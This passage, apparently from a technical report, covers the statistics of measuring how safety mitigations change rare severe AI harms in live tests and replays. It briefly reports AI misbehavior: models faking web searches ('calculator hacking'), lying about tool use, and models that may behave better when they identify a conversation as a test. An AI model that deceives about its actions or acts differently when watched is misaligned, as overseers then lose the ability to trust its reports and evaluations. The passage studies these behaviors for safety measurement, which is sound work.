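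Their live test began with a reference model handling all traffic for two days. The reference model then split traffic equally with the old model for two days to produce mixed logs. For the last three days, the reference model and four models trained on different selections from those logs each handled 20% of traffic. A click cost 19.6 units of local currency with the reference model, 9.7 with the model trained on shared logs and 10.7 with the one trained on separate logs. The two filtered models were closer to the reference, at 20.0 and 24.9. But the test is weak evidence that the filter works, because it covered only one advertiser on one exchange and the 95% confidence intervals were very wide (13 to 32 for the reference and 6 to 20 for shared logs).

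The simplest solution for a safety test is to freeze all models and classifiers in both arms. Freezing left some bias in Si's simulation because the platform wanted to measure an effect that included retraining. A safety developer can accept this bias if it describes the result as the effect of the frozen version.

### Assigning larger groups

To address displacement and shared workarounds, a developer must instead put people who can affect each other in the same arm. The smallest such group is a set of linked accounts. Anthropic traced accounts to the same operators through network addresses, shared payment methods and other account data. A developer could use similar signals to assign all linked accounts together and put any new account in the same arm as the accounts it resembles. Accounts the developer fails to link could still cause displacement.

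A few large groups can make this expensive. Suppose one unit in 1,000 is a group of 100 linked accounts and all the others are single accounts, so the average unit has 1.1 accounts. If ρ is 0.5, because a coordinated group tends to succeed or fail together, a design effect based on the average size would be only 1.05. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for groups of unequal size:

1 + [(CV² + 1)m̄ − 1]ρ

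Here m̄ is the average size and CV is the standard deviation of the sizes divided by m̄. The result is 5.5, so detecting the rise in level 4 harm from 20 to 30 per 100,000 would take about 2.2 million accounts per arm instead of 392,000. Scoring each group once would avoid the increase, but an operation with 100 accounts would then count no more than a single person.

Assignment by organization stops colleagues from switching between versions, and assignment by region also contains some of the workarounds that people share locally. Neither stops a workaround that spreads worldwide. Social media companies try to solve the equivalent problem by dividing users into clusters of friends, but some friendships cross the boundaries however they are drawn. *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined a Facebook network in which only 8% of users had all their friends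 in their own cluster. An AI developer usually doesn't even know who talks to whom.

Separating the arms completely can change the outcome. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran experiments at Snap in which all groups had the same version, but some viewers could see videos from only a fraction of creators. Cutting that fraction from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on videos from unfamiliar creators by 12.3%. Similarly, a safety classifier that learns from only half the available cases may perform worse than it would after a full rollout.

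### Comparing regions with different treated shares

A developer can measure displacement by varying the share of users who get the mitigation. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, did this with a program that helped young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a treatment share of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly selected which eligible people in each market got the help. After eight months, treated people were more likely to have a stable job. But they found that these gains came partly from untreated job seekers doing worse, and that the program had very little net benefit.

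The same design would show that the mitigation in the displacement example is useless. We again assume that half of the treated people who seek severe outputs switch to control accounts in their region, if there are any.

| Share of accounts treated | Severe cases per 100,000 treated accounts | Severe cases per 100,000 control accounts | Apparent effect | Severe cases per 100,000 in the whole region |
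|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 200 | – | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 201 | −50% | 200 |
| 10% | 100 | 211 | −53% | 200 |
| 50% | 100 | 300 | −67% | 200 |
| 90% | 100 | 1,100 | −91% | 200 |
| 100% | 200 | – | – | 200 |

The rate for the whole region never changes, which shows that the mitigation has no effect. A small test does not solve the problem, because in the 1% row control harm is almost normal but the apparent effect is still −50%.

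A staggered rollout can give a similar warning. If a developer treats 1% of accounts, then 10%, then 50%, a rising rate of severe harm in the control arm suggests displacement. A news event could cause the same rise, so it is better to randomize which regions move to a higher share first.

The problem with regions is that there are so few of them. Let k be the standard deviation of the regions' true harm rates divided by their average, and n the number of users in each region. Rutterford and colleagues give a formula for the number of regions per arm, which at 80% power is

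1 + 7.85 × {[p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)]/n + k²(p₀² + p₁²)} / (p₁ − p₀)²

The k² term does not shrink as n grows. If k is 0.5, detecting the 50% rise in level 4 harm takes about 30 regions per arm with 100,000 users each, or 3 million users per arm. Even with unlimited users in each region, it would take 27 regions per arm, and detecting a 10% rise would take 435, which is more than twice the number of countries.

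Pairing regions with similar past rates and treating one of each pair would help. If pairing reduced k to 0.2, about ten pairs would be enough to detect the 50% rise. But good pairs are hard to find for the most severe harm, because a region with 100,000 users has about 20 level 4 cases per test period, and chance alone makes that count vary by more than 20%. Pairing works better for milder harm, where past rates are more reliable. Rutterford and colleagues advise against trials with few clusters in general, partly because many methods of analysis perform poorly in them.

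The statistical theory for effects on whole distributions under interference is also new. *Uniform Inference on Quantile Effects under Network Interference* (2026) notes that most earlier work covers only averages, and *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) proposes a general framework for quantiles. The share of users above a fixed severity level is an average, so a developer can apply the older methods to one threshold at a time. Those methods still need enough independent groups, which a test of level 4 harm will rarely have.

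For level 4 harm, the best option is usually to assign linked accounts to the same arm and check whether harm in the control arm rises with the treated share. If the developer cannot rule out displacement, it should report that the true reduction in severe harm may be smaller than the measured one.

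## What if the rollout, the users or the records change during the test?

The calculations so far assume that the treated share never depends on the results, users come from one unchanging population, everyone gets the version assigned to them, and the records contain every outcome. Any of these assumptions can fail during a test of a live product. The remedies below come from economics, medicine and web experimentation. Using them to measure severe AI harm is still a proposal, and the AI numbers are invented.

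### When the treated share follows the harm rate

A safety team that expands a test in steps (a ramp-up) would probably raise the treated share after a quiet week and cut it after an incident.

Suppose a mitigation has no effect. Each week 200,000 new users join the test, and each stays in one arm and gets a score at the end of the week. After a first week with little harm, the developer raises the treated share from 10% to 50%. Then a new workaround spreads online, and the developer cuts the share back to 10% as a precaution. Moderate or high harm quadruples in both arms.

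| Week | Treated share | Treated users | Cases | Control users | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20,000 | 40 | 180,000 | 360 |
| 2 | 50% | 100,000 | 200 | 100,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 10% | 20,000 | 160 | 180,000 | 1,440 |
| Total | | 140,000 | 400 | 460,000 | 2,000 |

In each week, the two arms have the same rate of severe harm. But over the whole test, there are 286 cases per 100,000 treated users and 435 per 100,000 control users, so the useless mitigation seems to cut severe harm by 34%. This happens because 39% of control users arrived in the dangerous third week, compared with 14% of treated users. Even a mitigation that raised harm by 30% every week would seem to lower it by 15%.

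This reversal is a form of Simpson's paradox. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009) warned that ramp-ups at Microsoft could produce it. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing test in which an algorithm sent more traffic to whichever message seemed to be performing better. After day 8 it sent most traffic to message A, although message B did better on most days.

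The changing share violates the second condition for the DTE estimate, that assignment is unrelated to how users would fare. The remedy, which Fiez and colleagues also use, is to treat each week as a stratum and weight each user by the inverse of that week's probability of assignment to their arm. For the treated arm, this gives 40/0.1 + 200/0.5 + 160/0.1 = 2,400 cases, an estimate of the total if everyone had been treated. The control arm also comes to 2,400, so the false effect disappears. The developer can do this only if it has recorded when each user joined and which probability applied at the time.

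For rare harm, a simpler check that works well is to compare the treated arm's cases with the number expected from its share of users each week. If the mitigation has no effect, the treated arm should have about 10% of the cases in weeks 1 and 3 and 50% of those in week 2. That makes 400, which matches the table. If the mitigation raises harm by 30%, the treated arm would have 520 cases against an expected 436. The excess of 84 is almost five standard deviations, even though the pooled rates show a fall in harm. The sequential count of severe cases also has to use the share that applied when each user joined.

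Confidence intervals also need care, because the treated share in one week depends on chance results from earlier weeks. *Inference for Batched Adaptive Experiments* (Kemper and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) divides each period's estimated effect by its standard error, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the number of periods. In one of the paper's simulations, a simpler method that assumed equally variable outcomes in both arms gave false alarms 17% of the time instead of 5%. The paper's method relies on large numbers in every period, so it suits moderate harm better than level 4 harm. If the effect changes from week to week, the method estimates an average whose weights depend on how the rollout happened to go. *Kernel Treatment Effects with Adaptively Collected Data* (Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton, 2025) offers a test for comparing whole distributions in adaptive experiments.

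If one arm is empty for a week, no method can recover a comparison for that week. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) allows assignment probabilities to depend on past results in any way, but requires every arm's probability to stay above zero. If a developer suspects that the mitigation caused an incident, it should still cut the mitigation's share to zero and accept the gap in the data.

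Real rollouts also differ from the table because raising the share often moves existing control users into the treated arm, so their worst output may come from either version. *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments* (2014) adds that users who join later have had less time with the new version, so novelty can bias the comparison. The cleanest solution is to apply a new share only to new users and score everyone over the same length of time.

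### Stopping after a rare incident

A developer may decide to end the test as soon as a treated user receives a level 4 output. This may be the right decision, but it biases the treated arm's estimated harm rate upward. At a true rate of 30 per 100,000, the first case comes within 2,310 treated users half the time, and occasionally within the first hundred. Over many such tests, dividing one case by the number of treated users so far would give an average estimate of 243 per 100,000, eight times the true rate. The control arm's rate has no such bias, because control cases did not trigger the stop, so comparing the two arms makes the mitigation look less effective than it is.

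Statisticians call this rule inverse binomial sampling. *Asymptotically Optimum Estimation of a Probability in Inverse Binomial Sampling* (Mendo, 2010) traces its study to J. B. S. Haldane in 1945. If the test stops at the r-th case, after N users, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the rate. This requires r to be at least 2, so the correction doesn't work for a test that stops at the first case. For a test that stops at the fifth treated case, after 16,001 treated users, the corrected estimate is 25 per 100,000, compared with 31 from dividing cases by users.

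Stopping because the results look good causes the opposite error. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting medical trials, warns that investigators who take unplanned looks at the data after very few events may see an extreme result that arose by chance and greatly overestimate the benefit. Stopping because a treatment seems useless can make it look worse than it is. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* reports that the average bias across all trials with such a rule is often small, because few of them stop early, but can be substantial in those that do.

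A developer can avoid the problem by planning to stop at a fixed number of severe cases in both arms combined. This stopping rule doesn't depend on which arm the cases came from, so the conditional test described earlier remains valid. After an emergency stop, the developer should report an anytime-valid interval instead of the raw rates.

### New attacks and new model versions

The first condition for the DTE estimate is that users are independent draws from one population. During a month-long test, people may find new ways to attack the model, and the developer may update the system prompt or replace the model. Statisticians call these changes drift.

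Random assignment keeps the comparison fair when conditions change during the test, but it doesn't ensure that the result will hold afterward. Users who join either arm in the same week face the same news, attacks and updates, so the difference between the arms is a fair estimate of the mitigation's effect in that week. Suppose a mitigation cuts moderate or high harm from 200 to 100 per 100,000 for three weeks. In the fourth week, a new attack defeats both versions and raises the rate to 400 in each arm. With equal numbers of users every week, the average reduction over the four weeks would be 30%, from 250 to 175. That figure is correct for the month, but it is a poor forecast because the mitigation no longer works.

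More sophisticated statistics would not solve this. The confidence bands by Hultberg and colleagues allow the distribution to change, but even they cannot show the distribution at any single moment, because there is too little information.

Forecasting requires an assumption about what stays constant. Fiez and colleagues found that the performance of marketing messages varied greatly from day to day, but the gaps between messages were steadier. One of Lindon and Malek's tests assumes instead that outside events multiply the rates in all arms by the same factor. If a mitigation always halves severe harm, it prevents twice as many cases when attacks double, so the ratio is better to report than the difference. A new attack can break both assumptions if it defeats the mitigation but not the old safeguards, or the old safeguards but not the mitigation.

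The main check is a graph of each arm's weekly harm rate. If harm rises equally in both arms, the users or their methods have probably changed. If it rises only in the treated arm, people may be learning to evade the mitigation. At level 4, however, an arm with 100,000 new users a week would have only 20 or 30 cases, so the mitigation could stop working entirely without anyone noticing for weeks. *Modeling Covariate Transition for Efficient Estimation of Longitudinal Treatment Effects* (Chihara, Oka and colleagues, 2026) uses data collected during an experiment to estimate more precisely when an average effect appears and how long it lasts. This helps only if the earlier data predict later outcomes, which they rarely do for severe harm.

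Model updates are easier to handle because the developer controls them. If the developer updates the model in only one arm, the arms differ by both the update and the mitigation, so the test can't isolate the mitigation's effect. Updating both arms keeps the comparison fair, but the test then measures the mitigation's effect on a different system. The developer should record the model version that produced each output and estimate the effect separately before and after each update.

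To find out whether a mitigation keeps working after launch, a developer could withhold it from a random 1% of users. For a product with 100 million users, this control group would have about 200 level 4 cases per test period at the running example's rate. That is enough to detect a large change. But the developer would be leaving a million people without a safeguard it believes works. Displacement into this group would also exaggerate the mitigation's benefit.

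### Users who don't get the version they were assigned

Some users assigned to the mitigation will never encounter it because they keep an old version of the app or their requests go to another model. Others appear under several identities. According to Shankar (2024), A/B tests, including those that compare language model outputs, depend heavily on identifiers such as browser cookies and device IDs. Coey and Bailey (2016), in *People and Cookies*, note that one person's cookies can end up in both arms.

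Economists divide people into four types by how they respond to assignment. Compliers get the treatment if assigned to it and not otherwise. Never-takers don't get it in either case, always-takers get it in both cases, and defiers do the opposite of what their assignment implies. Nobody can tell directly which type a person is. In this example, 20% of users are never-takers and they account for most of the severe harm:

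| Type of user | Users per arm | Moderate or high, if assigned to control | Moderate or high, if assigned to mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliers | 80,000 | 80 | 40 |
| Never-takers | 20,000 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 100,000 | 200 | 160 |

Comparing the users who got the mitigation with those who didn't gives a biased estimate, because the second group contains all the never-takers. The first group has 40 cases among 80,000 users (50 per 100,000) and the second has 320 among 120,000 (267 per 100,000), an apparent fall of 81%. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) explains this bias, which is well known from clinical trials in which patients don't take their assigned drug.

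Comparing users by assignment gives the effect of assigning the mitigation, called the intent-to-treat effect. Here it is a 20% fall, from 200 to 160. Because assignment is random, the comparison is valid no matter how many people fail to comply.

#### The effect on compliers

The developer can also estimate the effect of receiving the mitigation by using assignment as an instrument, meaning a random influence on who receives it. The 40 prevented cases must all come from the compliers, the 80% of users whose exposure depended on their assignment. Dividing −40 by 0.8 gives an effect on compliers of −50 per 100,000, which matches the fall in their rate from 100 to 50.

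In *Beyond the Average*, Byambadalai and colleagues apply this reasoning to the whole distribution. Let Z be a user's assignment and D what the user actually received (1 for the mitigation, 0 for the existing system). The local distributional treatment effect, or LDTE, is the DTE among compliers:

LDTE(y) = Σ p(s) [F(y | Z = 1, s) − F(y | Z = 0, s)] / Σ p(s) [P(D = 1 | Z = 1, s) − P(D = 1 | Z = 0, s)]

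The numerator is the intent-to-treat effect on the share of users at or below y. The denominator is the share of compliers, which is the same at every severity level. To improve precision, the researchers adjust the numerator with predictions of each user's outcome and the denominator with predictions of whether each user receives the treatment. As with the ordinary DTE, they use cross-fitting and weights for the assignment shares. They prove that the estimator reaches the lowest possible variance in large samples.

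The formula requires two assumptions beyond the usual ones:

- **There are no defiers.** This is plausible if users can't choose their version.
- **Assignment affects harm only through the mitigation.** *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) calls this the exclusion restriction. It fails if, for example, treated users have to install an update that also changes other features.

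The second assumption also means that D should equal 1 if a user gets the mitigation in any conversation. If D = 1 meant "in most conversations", the formula would count users with a little exposure as unexposed, even though assignment could still affect them. Displacement to control accounts would also bias the LDTE.

#### Evidence from simulations and Oregon

The simulation results resemble those for the ordinary DTE. Gradient boosting cut the LDTE's typical error by up to 50%, while linear adjustment cut it by 1% to 10%. The machine learning intervals were again wider than necessary.

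Winners of the Oregon lottery gained only the right to apply for health insurance, so many remained uninsured. The researchers' 58% compliance figure counts everyone whose insurance status matched the lottery result, including people who would have stayed uninsured either way. In the sample, 27% of winners had insurance, compared with 11% of losers, so only about 16% of people were compliers as the formula defines them.

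Among compliers, insurance lowered the share of people with no emergency department visits by 9 percentage points (standard error 4.2) and raised the share with exactly five visits by 1.7 points (standard error 0.8). No other effect was significant. The researchers looked at 16 visit counts, so the result for five visits could easily be chance. Adjustment reduced the standard errors of the probability effects by 3.5% to 26.5% at most visit counts but slightly increased them at zero to three visits, which probably covered most people.

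A low share of compliers makes an effect on rare harm much harder to detect. The number of users needed to detect a given effect among compliers is roughly proportional to one over the square of their share. A test with 80% compliers needs about 56% more users than one with full compliance, and a test with Oregon's 16% would need 39 times as many.

#### Why compliers may be the wrong people

In the table, the mitigation halves severe harm among compliers, but 60% of the severe cases come from never-takers. A developer who announced a 50% reduction would be describing the effect on only the safer users. This pattern is plausible for real products because someone who wants a severe output may stay on an old version with weaker safeguards. A router that sends the riskiest conversations to a separate model without the mitigation also turns the most important users into never-takers. In advertising,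 *What Cookie-Based Advertising Effectiveness Fails to Measure* similarly found that people with cookies in both arms were more engaged and spent more than others.

The test doesn't show how the mitigation would affect never-takers. If all of them got it, their 120 cases could disappear, or all 20,000 could receive a severe output. The effect of giving everyone the mitigation could be anything from −160 to +19,840 per 100,000. The upper end is absurd, but ruling it out requires knowledge from outside the test. *Causal Inference with Auxiliary Observations* (Ota, Hoshino and Otsu) proposes a way to estimate effects beyond the compliers with extra data, including outcomes from before assignment. For severe harm, few users would have informative earlier outcomes.

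Compliance can also change after launch, for instance when the developer retires the old app. *Generalizing and transporting inferences about the effects of treatment assignment* (2022) shows that applying a trial's results elsewhere is much harder if taking part in the trial influenced who complied. The developer should report the intent-to-treat effect as the main result, alongside the share of users who received the mitigation. The LDTE is a useful supplement if the developer states whom it covers.

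### Missing users and missing conversations

A test can also lose outcome data. Some customers' contracts may forbid logging, software may crash before it saves a conversation, and a data-cleaning program may delete banned accounts. If the losses depend on the mitigation, the remaining users in the two arms are no longer comparable.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the MSN website in which removing real users from the data reversed the result. Engineers increased the number of rotating cards in an image display from 12 to 16. Some people used the new version so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them. The data showed a fall in engagement without those users and a rise once they were restored.

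The standard warning sign is a sample ratio mismatch, a split between the arms that differs from the planned one by more than chance would explain. Microsoft found a mismatch in about 6% of its tests. It checks the split before showing any results and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.0005. Lindon and Malek's sequential version of the check can catch a mismatch while the test is still running.

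After an alarm, the team has to find out where the users disappeared. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends separate checks at assignment, when the app loads the assigned version, and when the user first reaches the feature. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes a LinkedIn tool that compares the ratios for first-time and returning users.

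But these checks are far too weak to protect an estimate of severe harm. With 100,000 users per arm, one arm would have to lose about 1,550 users to trigger Microsoft's alarm. In the running example, only 1,100 treated users have any harm. If all of them were missing from the data, the mitigation would look perfect and the check would still usually pass.

A developer can do much better by saving a list of all users at assignment and counting how many in each arm have no score at the end. This comparison excludes the random variation in how many users each arm received. If 300 treated and 100 control users have no score, the difference is ten standard errors from zero.

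#### Conversations that end after a refusal

When the developer scores each user by their worst output, a refusal that ends a conversation doesn't create missing data, because the user's outputs are still on record. A ban doesn't either, provided the developer keeps the account's records and still counts the user. If the ban stops the user from receiving further severe outputs, that is part of the mitigation's effect.

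The error comes from analyzing only the conversations that continue. Suppose 1,000 people in each arm ask for seriously harmful help, half out of curiosity and half with determination. Without the mitigation, 10 curious and 50 determined people get it, or 6% of the total. With the mitigation, the curious people all leave after the first refusal, and 50 determined people still get help. Severe harm falls from 60 cases to 50, but the rate among the 500 people who continue is 10%, so the mitigation appears to increase harm.

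#### How much could the missing users matter?

When outcomes really are missing, a developer can find the lowest and highest possible rates of severe output in each arm by assuming first that none of the missing users had one, then that all of them did. Suppose each arm has 100,000 users, 1,000 of whom have missing outcomes, and the rest include 20 level 4 cases in the control arm and 30 in the treated arm. The control rate could then be anywhere from 20 to 1,020 per 100,000, and the treated rate from 30 to 1,030. The change in level 4 harm could therefore be anywhere from a decrease of 990 per 100,000 to an increase of 1,010.

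Even with 99% of the data complete, and before allowing for sampling error, this range is 200 times as wide as the observed difference of 10. The range would exclude zero only if at most nine users per 100,000 were missing from the control arm.

If a customer prohibited logging before the test began, the developer can leave that customer out of both arms, and the result will be valid for everyone else. But users who opt out after assignment have to stay in the calculation, because the mitigation may have influenced their choice.

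For the rest, the developer can work out how unusual the missing users would have to be to change the conclusion. If severe harm was at most ten times as common among them as among other users in their arm, the change is between about +8 and +13 per 100,000. The increase would disappear only if at least 10 of the 1,000 missing control users had a level 4 output, about 50 times the rate among the other control users. That would be surprising if a random server failure lost the records, but it is quite likely if they belong to accounts banned for serious misuse, so the developer should recover those accounts' records first.

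## Can replayed conversations or extrapolation cover what the live test misses?

All the designs so far leave some users without the mitigation so that the developer can count how many of them receive severe outputs. If the mitigation works, it would have prevented some of the harm to those users. Detecting a halving of level 4 harm, for example, takes about 47 severe cases in the control arm, about 23 of which the mitigation would have prevented. *Beyond ATE* (2025) compares large-scale AI deployment with clinical trials and argues that neither field can sacrifice safety or data to get the other.

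The most severe harms may also be too rare to occur during the test. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of one million. The developer would probably see no cases in either arm and learn almost nothing about the mitigation's effect on that failure.

Developers can get some evidence without live users by replaying old conversations, sampling many replies to the same message, or extrapolating from less extreme results. Researchers have tried each method, but using them to estimate a mitigation's effect on severe harm is still largely a proposal.

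### When is a control group acceptable?

A control group is easiest to defend when nobody knows whether the mitigation works. In the running example, a developer who gave the mitigation to everyone without a test might never find out that it makes level 4 harm more common. Control users keep the product everyone had before the test.

This defense weakens as evidence for the mitigation accumulates. If a developer already has convincing evidence that a filter blocks usable help with a weapon, measuring its effect more precisely doesn't justify leaving half the users without it. The potential victims may also be people who have never used the product and can't consent to the test or leave it.

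*Actually, It's About Ethics in Computational Social Science* (2015), which discusses research on online communities, warns that A/B tests can provoke adverse reactions and therefore need close monitoring. Monitoring limits the harm but doesn't eliminate it, because a stopping rule acts only after harm has occurred. The simplest sequential count described earlier needs at least eight severe cases before it can end a test.

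Often the developer can randomize between two protected versions instead. The control arm might keep the current classifier while the treated arm gets a new one, or both arms might have the classifier while only the treated arm gets the new safety training. Every user then has some safeguard, and the developer can still answer the usual practical question of whether to replace or extend the existing protection.

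The drawback is a smaller difference between the arms. Suppose level 4 harm is 20 per 100,000 with no safeguard, 10 with the current classifier and 8 with the new one. Comparing the current classifier with no safeguard takes about 235,000 users per arm, while comparing the two classifiers takes 3.5 million. The second test also can't show how much harm either classifier prevents. And when a developer builds its first safeguard against a new danger, it has no other protected version to compare it with. The developer may then be right to give the safeguard to everyone at once and look for evidence elsewhere.

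### What does replaying a conversation show?

To replay a conversation, the developer cuts off the record after one of the user's messages and has a model write the next reply. Doing this once with the mitigation and once without gives two replies to the same message. No user sees either reply, so nobody goes without protection, and nobody can switch accounts to get around a refusal.

Replays come closer than a live test to revealing both potential outcomes. A live test can only bound the number of people the mitigation made worse off, but replays let the developer count the messages that got a more severe reply with the mitigation than without it.

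Some of those differences will be due to chance, because models usually choose their words partly at random. If a message has a 50% chance of a severe reply from either version, the mitigated reply will be severe and the other harmless in a quarter of replays. To find out which messages the mitigation makes riskier, the developer has to generate many replies to each message from both versions and compare how often each version's replies are severe.

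Using the same messages for both versions also improves precision if the same messages tend to get severe replies from both. Suppose that, per million messages, 20 replies are severe without the mitigation and 30 with it, and that 15 messages get a severe reply from both versions. Those 15 cancel out, so only the 20 messages that get a severe reply from just one version add random error. Detecting the difference with 80% power then takes about 1.6 million messages, compared with 3.9 million for each version if they answered different messages.

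A replay cannot show how the user would have reacted to a different reply, such as a refusal, because the user's later messages in the record were reactions to the old one. If a mitigation halves the chance of a severe reply but users try twice as often, a replay will show severe replies falling by half even though users are about as likely as before to get one. Replays are also a poor test of mitigations that respond to a whole conversation, because the earlier replies in the record came from the old version.

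A developer who can also run a live test can learn from the gap between the two results. If replays show a 50% fall in severe replies per message but the live test shows no fall per user, users have probably offset the benefit by rephrasing or trying more often. Interference between the arms could also cause this gap, so the developer should check whether treated users sent more messages.

Another idea is to simulate the missing behavior by having language models play the users. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked out when such simulations can replace people. On data from past experiments by the media site Upworthy, the models' raw responses recovered only 39% of the effect on real people. Adjusting the responses with human data closed the gap, but the adjustment depends on two assumptions:

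- **Surrogacy:** the simulated response, together with the user's known characteristics, captures everything about how the treatment affects the real response.
- **Comparability:** simulated and real responses are related in the same way in the new test as in the data that the analyst used for the adjustment.

Persson and colleagues offer a check that can refute surrogacy for past treatments, but they conclude that verifying such results for a new treatment generally requires human outcomes. For severe harm, the adjustment would require data on how people who seek dangerous outputs reacted to similar mitigations. A developer with enough of those data would need the simulation much less.

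### How accurate were OpenAI's replays?

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used replays to predict how often new models would misbehave after release. They analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared successive models, but the procedure for comparing one model with and without a mitigation would be the same.

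The researchers drew random messages from conversations with an earlier model, had the new model answer them, and used an AI judge to count each kind of misbehavior. After the new model's release, they applied the same judge to its real replies. For GPT-5.4, they predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, from hate speech to lying about tool use. They finalized these predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the method after the model's release.

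The replays were good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Over three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, did so for seven (54%). Three of that test's six misses concerned extremist content. Every model scored 0.0% unsafe on the difficult prompts in that category, so the test predicted no change, but in one release the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies. With smaller changes included, the replays were right for 20 of 27 rates and the difficult prompts for 16. The percentages are only rough because the numbers are small and the same nine categories appear in all three releases.

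Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, replays did no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's. But they had smaller errors than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Even the previous model's rate, 11.0, was closer. The error came mainly from differences between the replay software and the live product, such as how tools behaved. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. If such differences affect both versions equally, they distort a comparison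 between them less. But a mitigation that depends on tools, or on a router that sends risky messages to another model, may work differently in a replay.

Misbehavior rates also varied from week to week during each model's deployment. For the typical category, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of it. A developer who compared harm before and after a launch could mistake ordinary fluctuation for the effect of a mitigation. Replays avoid this problem by giving both versions the same messages.

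Models also rarely identify replays as tests, which is an advantage over artificial tests. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones. The share for replays was close to 5.4%. A model that behaves better when it identifies a conversation as a test would appear safer in an artificial evaluation than it is in real use.

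AI agents are harder to replay because they act on files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to prevent. The OpenAI team therefore replayed records of its employees' coding sessions and had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a judge that saw a real and an imitated continuation mistook the imitation for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to chance.

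The study has several gaps in its coverage of severe harm. It left out business accounts, API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had opted out of data use. People who want dangerous help may well prefer some of those. It recorded whether a reply broke a rule but not how severe the harm was. Its search for new kinds of misbehavior could reliably find only those that occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies. Outside researchers can run a cruder version of the study on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with an average error of 2.4-fold instead of 1.75-fold.

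Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a million replays would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. They suggest replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the selection. Suppose a filter could identify the riskiest 1% of conversations, and these contained 90% of such failures. A million replays from that group would produce nine failures on average, compared with 0.1 from a random million. Choosing riskier conversations would not help if a new ability led to a failure that no old message could trigger.

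### Sampling many replies to the same message

Testing only one reply per message can miss a danger, because a model may answer safely thousands of times before it gives a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each question, 74% of the questions got at least one harmful reply. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%.

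More sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few replies per question, the Llama model answered fewer questions harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 replies per question it had answered more harmfully. A developer who compared two versions of a product using one reply per message could misjudge which is safer in the same way.

Drawing 10,000 replies to every message is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing replies from a modified model that gives harmful ones more often, then correcting for the modification. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of reply x and q(x) the modified model's. With k replies from the modified model, the estimated chance of a harmful reply is

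(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the modified model once in ten. Each harmful reply then counts as about one-thousandth of a case. In 500 replies there would be about 50 harmful ones, which gives 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all. Angell and colleagues found that importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies.

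The judge's errors matter even more with this method. In the example, a typical harmless reply has a weight of about 1.1, because the modified model gives such replies slightly less often than the original. If the judge wrongly called one of them harmful, that mistake would count as much as 1,100 real harmful replies and raise the estimate to 23 times the true rate. A person should therefore check every reply that the judge calls harmful, especially those with large weights.

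The modified model must also be able to produce every harmful reply that the original could. If it almost never gives a harmful reply that the original gives more often, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high. Deliberately causing many severe failures may also be dangerous, even during an evaluation, as Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. The danger is much greater for an agent with access to real systems than for a chatbot whose replies only researchers see.

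Importance sampling measures the risk of one message, but users send many different ones, and the experiment with reworded questions described earlier showed that wording affects the risk. If a share s of messages has a risk above some level, the chance that at least one of n messages does is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For example, if s is one in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that a set of 5,000 messages includes at least one that risky. Angell and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the highest risk among 70% of their reworded questions from the other 30%. But the calculation only works for levels of risk that some tested message has reached, and going beyond them requires extrapolation.

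### Extrapolating to losses larger than any in the test

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with events beyond the range of the data. It is easiest to follow for an outcome in real units, such as the dollars that a user loses to a scam. For many heavy-tailed outcomes, the share of people above a high value y is roughly proportional to y^(−1/γ). The number γ is the tail index, and a larger γ means that extreme values are more common. If one user in M loses more than some high amount, the amount that only one in N exceeds is approximately

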